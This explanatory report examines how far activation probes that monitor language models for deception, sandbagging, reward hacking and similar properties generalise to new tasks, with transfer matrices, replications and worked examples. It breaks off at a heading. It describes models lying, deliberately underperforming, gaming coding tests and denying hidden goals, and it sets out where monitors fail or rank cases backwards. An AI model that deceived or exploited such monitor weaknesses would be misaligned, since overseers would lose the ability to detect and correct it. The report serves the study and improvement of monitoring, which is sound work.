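# How far safety probes generalise beyond the tasks they were tested on

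## What a safety probe is and what its test score measures

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and returns a score for some property that matters for safety, such as whether the model is lying, whether it is gaming a test, or whether a user wants its help with a cyberattack. Training a probe does not change the model. Researchers first used probes to study what neural networks represent, and some AI developers now also run them as monitors on products in public use.

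The main doubt about probes is whether they generalise. A probe that separates honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly on one dataset often does much worse on another, and sometimes it ranks the honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. How much a high test score means therefore depends on how the test examples relate to the training examples.

### How developers build a probe

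A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The largest of Google's open Gemma 3 models has 27 billion parameters and 62 layers, and each of its activations has 5,376 entries (Kumar, 2026, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*).

Training a probe starts with labelled transcripts, which record what a user wrote and what the model answered. A transcript is labelled 1 (a positive) if the property the probe is meant to detect is present and 0 (a negative) if it is absent. The labelling rule limits what the probe can at best detect. For example, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) marks a transcript as positive when the model states something it believes to be false, and leaves out misleading statements that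 are true. This rule trains a probe to detect knowing falsehoods, a narrower category than deception.

The developer then runs every transcript through the model and stores the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Transcripts differ in length, so the next step, pooling, reduces the many token activations to one vector of fixed size. Kumar keeps only the activation at the last token of the answer. Another common choice is the average over all tokens. With averaging, the score of a linear probe is

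s = w · x̄ + b, where x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations of the n tokens, x̄ is their average, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of an activation, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the transcript's average activation lies along it.

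Logistic regression turns each score s into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and chooses w and b to minimise the total penalty over the training transcripts. The penalty is −log p for a positive and −log(1 − p) for a negative, so a confident wrong answer adds a far larger penalty than a hesitant one.

For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, this procedure sets 5,376 weights and a constant, and Kumar's training portion for each dataset has 1,200 transcripts. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels exactly, even if the labels are random, and many different directions w would do so. Fitting the training labels is therefore no evidence that the probe works, so researchers have to score it on transcripts not used in training.

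The last choice is the threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. A common method is to score a set of harmless transcripts and pick the value that only 1% of them exceed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of probes for cyberattack requests, instead uses the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors. In that sum, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

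### AUROC, recall and false-positive rate

Suppose a finished probe gives these scores to six transcripts it has not met before, and the threshold is 2.

| Transcript | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | deceptive | 4.0 |
| B | deceptive | 2.5 |
| C | honest | 1.5 |
| D | deceptive | 0.5 |
| E | honest | −1.0 |
| F | honest | −2.0 |

The probe flags A and B. Recall is the share of true cases flagged, here two of three. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, here none of three. Every choice of threshold trades recall against false positives. Lowering the threshold to 0 catches D but also wrongly flags C, so recall rises to 100% and the false-positive rate to one in three.

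AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the ranking without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The six transcripts form nine pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript. The deceptive transcript scores higher in every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance level is 0.5. If the signs of all six scores were flipped, the ranking would reverse and the AUROC would be 1/9, with the honest transcript scoring higher in eight of the nine pairs.

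AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can stay the same while a monitor gets worse. Adding 1 to every score in the table leaves the ranking unchanged but puts C above the threshold of 2, which raises the false-positive rate from zero to one in three with no gain in recall. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows this happening in practice. After one model update, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC barely moved.

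A probe can also have a good AUROC but poor recall at the low false-positive rates that a monitor needs. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The mean AUROC on outside datasets was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

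Even a 1% false-positive rate produces a lot of false alarms when true cases are rare. If 100 of a million transcripts are deceptive, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 95 deceptive transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is correct.

### Why developers want probes

A second language model can read and judge the text instead of a probe, but it must process every conversation, and if it is about as capable as the first model, it can double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes while answering, so it adds roughly one multiplication per probe weight for each token.

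Estimates of how much computation probes save depend on what they are compared with. McKenzie and colleagues estimated a roughly million-fold saving over medium-sized language models used as monitors, and Kramár and colleagues estimated a saving of more than 10,000-fold over Gemini models. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic assumed that a probe adds 0.1% to the main model's computation and a large separate classifier adds 25%. They call the probe figure illustrative because the real one depends on confidential details. Their linear probes detected requests about biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, which is good performance for so little computation but well short of the best classifier they tested.

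Probes are therefore usually used in a cascade, where the probe screens all traffic and a language model examines only the doubtful cases. In the Gemini study, passing about 8% of cases to a language model gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a production-grade system that combines linear probes with other classifiers and a cascade. It uses one fortieth of the computation of its baseline classifier, but this saving comes from the whole design, not just the probes.

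Probes may also catch problems that a text-only monitor cannot, because a model's text can look innocent when the computation behind it is not. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a clean example from two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so the denials don't show which model is lying, but the activations might.

### The result that set expectations

Much of the optimism about deception probes comes from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using two simple datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed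 insider trading and one where it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (sandbagging).

The probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on the evaluation datasets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chat unrelated to deception, it flagged 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. These figures were striking because the test data differed so much from the training data. A direction learned from plain instructions and role play seemed to carry over to a model hiding a crime from its users, as one would hope if the model represented deception in a single general way.

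Ordinary chat is an easy set of negatives, because a recipe resembles a deceptive report on a share trade far less than an honest report does. The 1% figure applies to the chat, and the AUROC involves no threshold, so neither gives the share of honest trading reports that the probe would flag as deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought probes were promising for future monitoring but judged current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". Later tests on the same datasets with smaller models gave much lower scores.

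### How far test data can lie from training data

In this report, a task is a source of examples with its own scenario, format and labelling rule, such as role-play lies or deliberate underperformance on a quiz. A probe is trained on data from the source task and then applied to a different task, the target task. A target task is unseen only if nothing from it was used to train the probe or to choose its layer, sign, threshold or prompt. Test data can move away from the training data in six steps: new examples of the same task, a new topic, a new format or style, a new kind of behaviour, a new model or version, and real use.

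The standard test in machine learning, a random split, covers only new examples of the same task. Kumar randomly split 2,000 transcripts per dataset into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. On a dataset of factual questions, where one system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) asked for honesty and another for falsehoods, the same-task AUROC was at least 0.998 for all four sizes of Gemma 3. The probes had therefore not merely memorised the training transcripts. But the test transcripts came from the same two kinds of prompt, in the same format and from the same model, so anything that correlated with the label in training also did so in the test.

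A feature that goes with the label in the source task but isn't the property of interest is called a shortcut, and a random split cannot expose it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) trains probes to tell whether a model is facing a test or an ordinary request, using benchmark questions as the tests and casual messages as the ordinary requests. Format alone gives nearly 100% accuracy for this comparison, so the paper evaluates the probes on reformatted data instead of a held-out split. If near-copies of one transcript land on both sides of a split, it may not even test the probe on new examples. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) guards against this by removing exact duplicates and keeping transcripts built from a shared template on the same side of the split.

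Testing a probe on a new topic is somewhat harder because the probe can't rely on topic-specific vocabulary, though it can still rely on the format of the prompts. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on lies about geography, science or history each scored a perfect 1.000 on lies about the other two subjects. The trial was small, with 12 facts per subject and a model of 1.5 billion parameters. All three subjects also used the same template for eliciting lies, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

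A probe can fail when the style of the text changes. Kumar tested probes on honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose. Probes trained only on plain answers fell to chance on the largest model. The difference between honest and deceptive answers was still detectable, because probes whose training data included some of the styles did well on the others.

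When a probe is tested on a new kind of behaviour, the meaning of the positive label changes, along with the surface features of the examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes appeared to generalise this far. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Average AUROC was 0.99 on the type of lie in the training data but 0.67 on new types, even with full access to the model and the largest training set in the study.

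A probe's score can fall when the monitored model is updated, even if the task stays the same. Duan froze probes for four properties, such as harmful requests and personal data, and scored them again after routine updates to two models. Quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, rarely lowered the scores much, with at most 3.3% of cases in any group of these updates losing 0.05 AUROC or more. After fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, between 43% and 54% of cases lost that much.

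In real use, these changes occur together, conversations can be any length, some users try to evade the monitor, and no labels show when it has failed. Datasets can only approximate these conditions. To approximate long inputs, Kramár and colleagues placed requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts filled with whole code repositories. Their basic linear probe, which averages over all tokens and was trained only on short prompts, missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in long ones.

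## Measured results when probes meet tasks they were not trained on

Researchers usually measure transfer between tasks by training one probe per task and scoring every probe on every task. The scores form a transfer matrix, with one row for each training task and one column for each test task. The diagonal shows how each probe scores on its own task, and the other cells show how it scores on tasks it was not trained on.

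### A transfer matrix for three kinds of deception

Kumar built transfer matrices for Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using three datasets of honest and deceptive answers. All three datasets use system prompts to create the contrast between honesty and deception.

- **Factual questions.** This is the dataset from the first section, in which the model answers each of 1,000 questions both honestly and falsely. About a third of the questions come from each of three public collections: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MMLU.
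- **Role play.** In 1,000 conversational scenarios, the model plays a character whose part calls for deception.
- **Belief contradiction.** In 1,000 examples from a benchmark called MASK, the model's stated answer contradicts what it appears to believe.

Kumar planned a fourth dataset, for sandbagging, but no model size produced more than one usable example. An example counted only if the model answered correctly when told to be honest and wrongly when told to underperform.

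These are the AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model:

| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | Factual questions | Role play | Belief contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Belief contradiction | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Each row shows one probe's results on the three tasks. The probe trained on factual questions ranks held-out factual answers perfectly but performs no better than chance on role play. On belief contradictions, it scores 0.147, which means it ranks about 85% of pairs backwards, scoring the honest answer higher than the deceptive one.

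Transfer between two tasks depends on which one the probe was trained on. A probe trained on role play scores 0.774 on factual questions, while one trained on factual questions scores 0.460 on role play. A result in only one direction is therefore weak evidence about transfer in the other.

Each test portion has 200 honest and 200 deceptive transcripts, so a probe with no information would usually score between about 0.44 and 0.56, and scores in that range can't be distinguished from chance. Of the six off-diagonal cells, two are at chance, three are reversed and one shows useful transfer. You can't see these differences in their average, 0.418. An average near 0.5 can come from probes that carry no information about the target, or from a mixture of probes that work and probes that work backwards.

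Kumar concludes that types of deception become more separate inside larger models, but the matrices support this only weakly. The off-diagonal average rises from 0.53 at 1 billion parameters to 0.55 at 4 billion and 0.58 at 12 billion, then falls to 0.42 in the largest model. Single cells also vary widely: for probes trained on factual questions and tested on belief contradiction, the AUROC is 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147 as the models get larger. So even within one model family, the matrix for one size doesn't reliably predict the matrix for the next.

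The perfect scores on the diagonal may come from detecting the instruction to lie more than the lie itself. When told to lie about a factual question, the 27-billion-parameter model still included the correct answer 38% of the time, according to a simple text match. Kumar kept these examples and labelled them deceptive. The probe scored almost the same on them (0.998) as on the successful lies (1.000).

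### Whether the choice of layer explains the failures

In these matrices, each probe reads the layer where it did best on its own source task. The low scores might reflect a poor choice of layer if the target task is easier to read at another one. Kumar checked this at the two larger sizes by comparing three versions of each off-diagonal test. The table gives their mean AUROCs.

| Version of the probe | 12B | 27B |
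|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested at the source task's best layer | 0.711 | 0.602 |
| Same weights, applied at the target task's best layer | 0.622 | 0.441 |
| Retrained on source data at the target task's best layer | 0.663 | 0.574 |

Moving a probe's weights to another layer lowers the score, as expected, because training fitted them to different activations. Retraining the probe at the new layer recovers part of the loss, but the score stays slightly below the original. Using the target task's best layer therefore doesn't improve transfer. In the largest model, one probe retrained this way on belief contradiction scored only 0.298 on factual questions.

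The top row is supposed to reproduce the transfer matrices, but the off-diagonal cells of those matrices average 0.575 and 0.418, well below the row's 0.711 and 0.602. This discrepancy is unexplained, so the absolute values are doubtful, though the comparison between rows may still hold.

The check also covers only one alternative layer per task, chosen for its same-task score, and that choice is close to arbitrary. On factual questions, same-task AUROC stays above 0.996 at every layer past the first 30% of the network. Kumar's uncertainty interval for the best layer of the 27-billion-parameter model runs from layer 9 to layer 61, out of 62. A layer chosen for how well its probes transfer might do better.

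### A replication on Apollo Research's transcripts

Kumar's datasets differ from those behind the optimistic 2025 result of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Apollo Research, which published that result, also released its transcripts and probe scores, and a replication from August 2026 used them. The replication's author first recalculated nine published AUROCs from the released scores and got exactly the same values.

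The author then trained new probes on five smaller models, three from Meta's Llama 3 series (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Google's Gemma 2 series (2 and 9 billion). The three datasets covered role play, insider trading and sandbagging. Each probe was a logistic regression on activations averaged over the response, taken from a layer 27.5% of the way through the model, the same relative depth Apollo Research had used.

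There were six cross-task tests per model, 30 in all. Mean same-task AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Mean cross-task AUROC was 0.468, and 11 of the tests scored below 0.5.

The worst results came from training on role play and testing on sandbagging:

| Model | AUROC, role play to sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
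| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

The standard errors are at most 0.016, so chance cannot explain these scores. This one pairing failed in the same direction in every model. The other 25 tests average 0.52, so most of the probes carried little usable information across tasks on average.

The biggest limit of the replication is that a 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the text and the small models only read it. The sandbagging labels record whether the large model deliberately gave a worse answer than it could. A 1-billion-parameter model may not know the right answer, so its activations need not contain anything about deliberate underperformance. Yet the same-task AUROC for sandbagging was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every model, even the smallest, which suggests these probes relied at least partly on a shortcut in the text.

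The tasks also differ in format. The role-play data are free conversations and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the test can't separate the effect of changing the format from the effect of changing the kind of deception. It also doesn't show that the original probe fails on the 70-billion-parameter model, and the author trained no new probes on that model's activations.

A smaller weakness is that the role-play probe on Llama-3.1-8B narrowly missed a threshold the author had set in advance, a same-task AUROC of 0.94, which it had to reach before the transfer tests could begin. Results from a single random split varied from 0.88 to 0.97 because only about 17 honest dialogues were left for validation. The author switched to five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, got 0.9365, and ran the transfer tests anyway. Such a small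 shortfall could hardly explain a score of 0.157.

### The same source, target and model with a different result

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, appear to have run the same test. They too trained a probe on Apollo Research's role-play data and applied it to sandbagging, with activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe's AUROC was 0.606, slightly better than chance, whereas the replication's was 0.157, which means its scores were strongly reversed.

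The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | August 2026 replication | Yoo and Skapars |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | about layer 9 of 32 | layer 15 of 32 |
| Scaling of activations | none described | standardised using the role-play data |
| Regularisation strength | not stated | 10 |
| Role-play transcripts | 84 honest, 203 deceptive | 59 honest, 172 deceptive |
| Sandbagging transcripts | 512 honest, 420 deceptive | 375 honest, 246 deceptive |
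| AUROC | 0.157 | 0.606 |

Any of these differences could matter. Yoo and Skapars took layer 15 from an earlier study in which it had given the best transfer between tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. Standardising shifts and rescales each entry of the activations so that all entries have the same average and spread. Without it, entries with large values can dominate the probe.

Regularisation adds a term to the training loss that penalises large weights. It matters a great deal here because each activation of this model has 4,096 entries, while both studies had fewer than 300 role-play transcripts. With so few examples, many directions fit the training data, and regularisation determines which one the probe learns. Directions that do equally well on role play can give very different rankings on sandbagging. The two studies also used different sets of labelled examples, as their transcript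 counts show.

Neither study changed these settings one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. A useful next step would be to run the replication's code at layer 15, then add the scaling, then change the regularisation, checking after each change whether the ranking reverses. Until someone does this, neither number should be treated as the definitive score for transfer from role play to sandbagging on this model.

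Even the better score, 0.606, is poor, because the probe still ranks the honest and deceptive answers in the wrong order in 39% of pairs. A probe that Yoo and Skapars trained on the sandbagging data itself reached 0.869, so the activations held far more information than the role-play probe picked up. The role-play probe transferred better to insider trading, scoring 0.706 on reports in which the model could admit or hide the trade and 0.874 on follow-up questions asking the model to confirm that it had used no inside information. Probes trained on those two tasks scored 0.936 and 0.950 respectively. A probe trained on one task can therefore lose little performance on one new task and much more on another.

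### Why a reversed probe cannot simply be flipped

A reversed probe still carries information, because flipping the sign of every score would turn the replication's 0.157 into 0.843. All five of the replication's role-play probes would then score between about 0.73 and 0.84 on sandbagging, better than Yoo and Skapars's 0.606.

A probe's scores on a new task don't show whether they need to be flipped, because either the high or the low scores could belong to the deceptive transcripts. To find out, the developer has to label some of the transcripts. When the reversal is strong, a few dozen labels would probably be enough, but the task is then no longer unseen, because its labels have helped the developer decide whether to flip the scores.

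Flipping a probe's sign also cannot repair a probe that works on one task and is reversed on another. In Kumar's largest model, the role-play probe scored 0.774 on factual questions and 0.222 on belief contradictions. Flipping it gives 0.226 and 0.778, which only moves the failure from one task to the other. Choosing the sign for a monitor on live traffic would require first knowing which kind of deception was present.

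For the same reason, a paper should not report the AUROC for whichever sign of the probe scores higher. That number can never fall below 0.5, so even random probes would look slightly useful on average.

### Other kinds of lie

The tests so far use at most a few kinds of deception. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes more broadly in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. They also transferred to some of the existing tests of role play, insider trading and sandbagging, though unevenly.

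The same probes almost completely failed on two other datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One dataset covers sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after adding a made-up user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user.

In the other dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so the user expects a false statement and a true one counts as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary true and false statements. This reversal is unsurprising because the labelling rule is also reversed.

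The probes transferred well between the five types of statement, but Ying and colleagues had chosen the layer and the type of probe based on transfer among those same five types. By the strict definition, these were therefore not unseen tasks, and the scores may be somewhat too high. The failures on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies are harder to dismiss, since the same settings had worked well elsewhere.

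In all the deception tests above, researchers used a prompt to get the model to lie. A developer would worry more about a model that has picked up a hidden aim in training and lies to protect it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on 13 models that they had fine-tuned to behave in some hidden way and deny it. For example, one model believes that the user is female and uses this when translating into French, but claims not to know the user's gender when asked. The hidden belief appears in the model's written reasoning, which is some evidence that the denial is a lie.

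Cooney and colleagues scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which chance is 0.5. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models were told to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The best of them on the trained models, at 0.65, was a probe trained on transcripts that end with a follow-up question about whether the model had lied. A probe of the kind used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues was close to chance on these models.

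Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so part of the fall could come from the probe's scores shifting while their ranking stayed the same. A language model that read the written reasoning did much better, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the selection process favoured models whose hidden beliefs are readable in their reasoning.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes both prompted lies and lies that come from training. Cooney and colleagues report that probes and classifiers based on output probabilities both performed near chance in many of its settings. They also urge caution about both good and bad results of this kind, because in seven families of existing models trained to deceive, they found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If a detector misses such a "lie", the example may have been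 mislabelled.

Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the threshold for the 2025 result. Correcting it lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate from the published figure of more than 95% to 73.2%. The error does not affect the published AUROCs.

### Results beyond deception

Probes that detect high-stakes conversations are the clearest case of good transfer. McKenzie and colleagues trained them only on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including chats written by people, medical notes, doctor-patient conversations, mental-health text and requests that involve software tools. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, far better than most cross-task results for deception.

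Several features of the study made good transfer more likely. GPT-4o rated the stakes in the training data and all six test sets by the same procedure, so the label meant the same thing throughout. McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations with middling or uncertain ratings. They also removed training examples that a simple word count could classify, which eliminated some shortcuts the probes could have learned. Finally, a reader can usually judge the stakes from the text alone, as with a question about chest pain, but can't tell whether a false statement is a lie without knowing what the model believes.

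McKenzie and colleagues chose their preferred type of probe by its average score on development examples from four of the six test datasets, so those four were not fully unseen. The other two, on mental health and on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, had no development examples, which makes them a cleaner test.

Detectors for hallucination, where a model states something false without any intention to deceive, fall between these extremes. *TriLens* (2026) reports transfer matrices for three detectors over four benchmarks:

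| Detector | Mean same-task AUROC | Mean cross-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *TriLens* | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |

All three lose between 0.06 and 0.10, compared with more than 0.4 in the deception replication. SAPLMA is a classifier on activations. *TriLens* uses a summary of the activations that measures how uncertain the model's provisional next-word prediction is at each layer. All 12 of the cross-task scores for *TriLens* were at least 0.79. At least three of the benchmarks (SQuAD2, HaluEval and TriviaQA) involve answering questions, so the change of task is probably smaller than the change from role play to multiple-choice sandbagging.

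Probes for evaluation awareness have had moderate success. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), six probes with different training sets scored between 0.642 and 0.829 on one further dataset. Random control probes scored 0.517, and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584. Each probe's score comes from its best-performing layer, so the scores are inflated if that layer was chosen using the target data.

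A good score on a new dataset is weak evidence that a probe measures the property it is named after. One of the six probes was trained on truthful statements, which have no obvious connection with being tested, yet it scored 0.795. A probe trained on direct contrasts between testing and real use scored only slightly higher, at 0.816.

Detectors of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the task's designers intended, can transfer well between some forms of it and poorly between others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) covers three forms: flattering the user, padding answers, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. A detector trained on flattery or padding scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, close to its same-task level. Scores for transfer to or from coding were lower, between 0.55 and 0.62. A developer who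 had tested only flattery and padding would have greatly overestimated how well the detector generalises.

Some tests of reward-hacking monitors change the model but not the task. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its monitor on data from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on harmless examples and one entirely on reward hacking. It then tests the monitor on models fine-tuned on mixtures of both kinds of example. These models were not used to train the monitor, but all the hacking examples come from the same dataset, so success on this test would not show that the monitor works on another form of hacking.

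Other evidence comes from changing a model's activations instead of scoring them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating. They found a direction by taking the difference between the model's activations when it decided to cheat and when it declined to. Limiting how far activations could move along this direction reduced cheating on the coding problems. It also reduced reward hacking on ordinary-language questions, which were not used to find the direction. Pushing activations towards hacking made characters in the model's short stories lie more often.

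This suggests that the direction is related to more than coding. But Meek and colleagues measured changes in behaviour on the questions outside coding and did not report detection scores for them, so we don't know how well a probe along that direction would rank hacked and honest answers there. The limits on the activations did not carry over to the ordinary-language questions, where activations had a different distribution, so the team had to set aside 91 of its 400 examples to choose new limits.

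## How a probe comes to rely on features of its training task

A probe can score perfectly on its own task and rank another task's examples backwards because nothing in its training specifies which property it should detect. Logistic regression uses only activations and labels, and it gives weight to anything in the activations that helps separate positives from negatives. If every deceptive transcript in the training task also has a certain format, the probe can fit the labels equally well by detecting deception, the format or both.

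### An example with two features

Suppose that only two features of the activations matter, each coded as +1 if present and −1 if absent. Feature 1 is the property, deception. Feature 2 is a format cue, such as a role-play instruction at the start of the prompt. In the source task, both are +1 in every deceptive transcript and −1 in every honest one. The probe's score, leaving out the constant, is

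s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

Because f₁ and f₂ are always equal in training, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the score. The weights (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 3) all give deceptive transcripts a score of 4 and honest ones −4, so they have the same loss on the training data and on a random held-out split.

Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, breaks the tie, but for reasons unrelated to deception. It favours whichever feature is larger in the activations, because a large feature needs only a small weight. If the cue shifts the activations about 1.7 times as far as the property does, a penalty on squared weights makes it count about three times as much (1.7² ≈ 3). Take the fitted weights to be (1, 3). The same probe then gives very different results on different tasks:

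| Task | Scores of deceptive transcripts | Scores of honest transcripts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the label (source task) | 4 | −4 | 1.00 |
| Cue absent | −2 | −4 | 1.00 |
| Cue present in a random half of each group | 4 or −2 | 2 or −4 | 0.75 |
| Cue reversed | −2 | 2 | 0.00 |

When the cue is reversed, a deceptive transcript scores 1 − 3 = −2 and an honest one scores −1 + 3 = 2, so the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. When the cue is absent from every transcript, all the scores are negative, but the small weight on the property still puts every deceptive transcript above every honest one. Shortcuts can also explain transfer that works in only one direction, as in Kumar's transfer matrices. A probe trained where the cue is absent has to use the property, so it also works where the cue is present.

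The model represents deception equally well in all four rows, and a probe with weights (1, 0) would succeed on every task. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) likewise describes failed transfer as a case where the model may well represent the behaviour, but the probe has learned correlations specific to one dataset.

A cue can gain weight even if it doesn't match the label throughout the training data. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training examples. (This is Abhinav Kumar, not the author of the Gemma study.) Even when the intended property alone separates the labels perfectly, such a classifier gives the cue some weight if the cue separates the labels among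 the examples nearest the boundary. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution if it trains for long enough on data that a linear classifier can separate without error.

For example, suppose the hard examples have a property value of ±1 and a matching cue of ±1, while the easy ones have a property value of ±3 and an opposing cue of ∓1. A probe that reads only the property has a margin of 1. A probe that weights both features equally has a margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41, so training favours it even though the cue doesn't improve accuracy. On a new task where the cue is reversed in the hard examples too, this probe scores them all 0 and can't separate the deceptive ones from the honest ones.

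### Two labels that agree on every training example

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, created this ambiguity in real language models with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. In conversations with rivals they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the true bit and for the called-for answer must add up to 1.

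Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival in every test conversation. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally conversations had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when the model spoke to rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second result shows that a linear probe could still read the truth, so the first does not show that the model had learned to hide it.

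The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probes may have read a stored copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, and probes trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance up to layer 16 before rising to 1.000. This is evidence that they were not just reading a copied token.

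A probe's same-task score does not show which feature it relies on. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B that differed only in the wording of the system prompt used for their training data. Under one of those prompts, both classified held-out ally conversations without error, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### The instruction to lie

Most deception datasets get their positive examples by telling the model to lie, so a probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the deception. Kumar's factual questions can be used to test this because the models often failed to lie when told to. Under the deceptive prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model still answered that beavers build lodges and that the pituitary is the master gland. Depending on model size, 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive contained the correct answer.

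As with the largest model, Kumar's scores for the 4-billion-parameter model were nearly equal, with an AUROC of 0.998 on successful lies and 0.999 on failed ones. In the largest model's data, 38% of the lies failed. A perfect detector of false answers would rank the other 62% above the honest answers but could only guess on the failures, because those answers were true, so its AUROC would be about 0.62 + 0.38/2 = 0.81. The actual probe scored 1.00, so it must have been detecting something that successful and failed lies share.

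The split into successful and failed lies is imperfect because it relies on matching text. One answer correctly set the musical *South Pacific* in World War II but counted as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". Such errors put some answers in the wrong group, but they could explain a score of 0.999 on failed lies only if almost all of those answers were really false.

Kumar concludes that the probe detects the "deceptive prompt regime", the state of a model that has been instructed to deceive. That state might include an intention to deceive, which could persist even when the lie fails, or it might be little more than a trace of the instruction. AUROC already exceeded 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, which fits the simpler explanation, a trace of the instruction. Kumar therefore excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing where to read the activations, but later layers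 can still carry information about the prompt.

In a control experiment by Jayabahu, the inserted responses gave no value for the secret bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions. A monitor that relies on the difference in instructions could miss a model that deceives without being told to.

### A shared template

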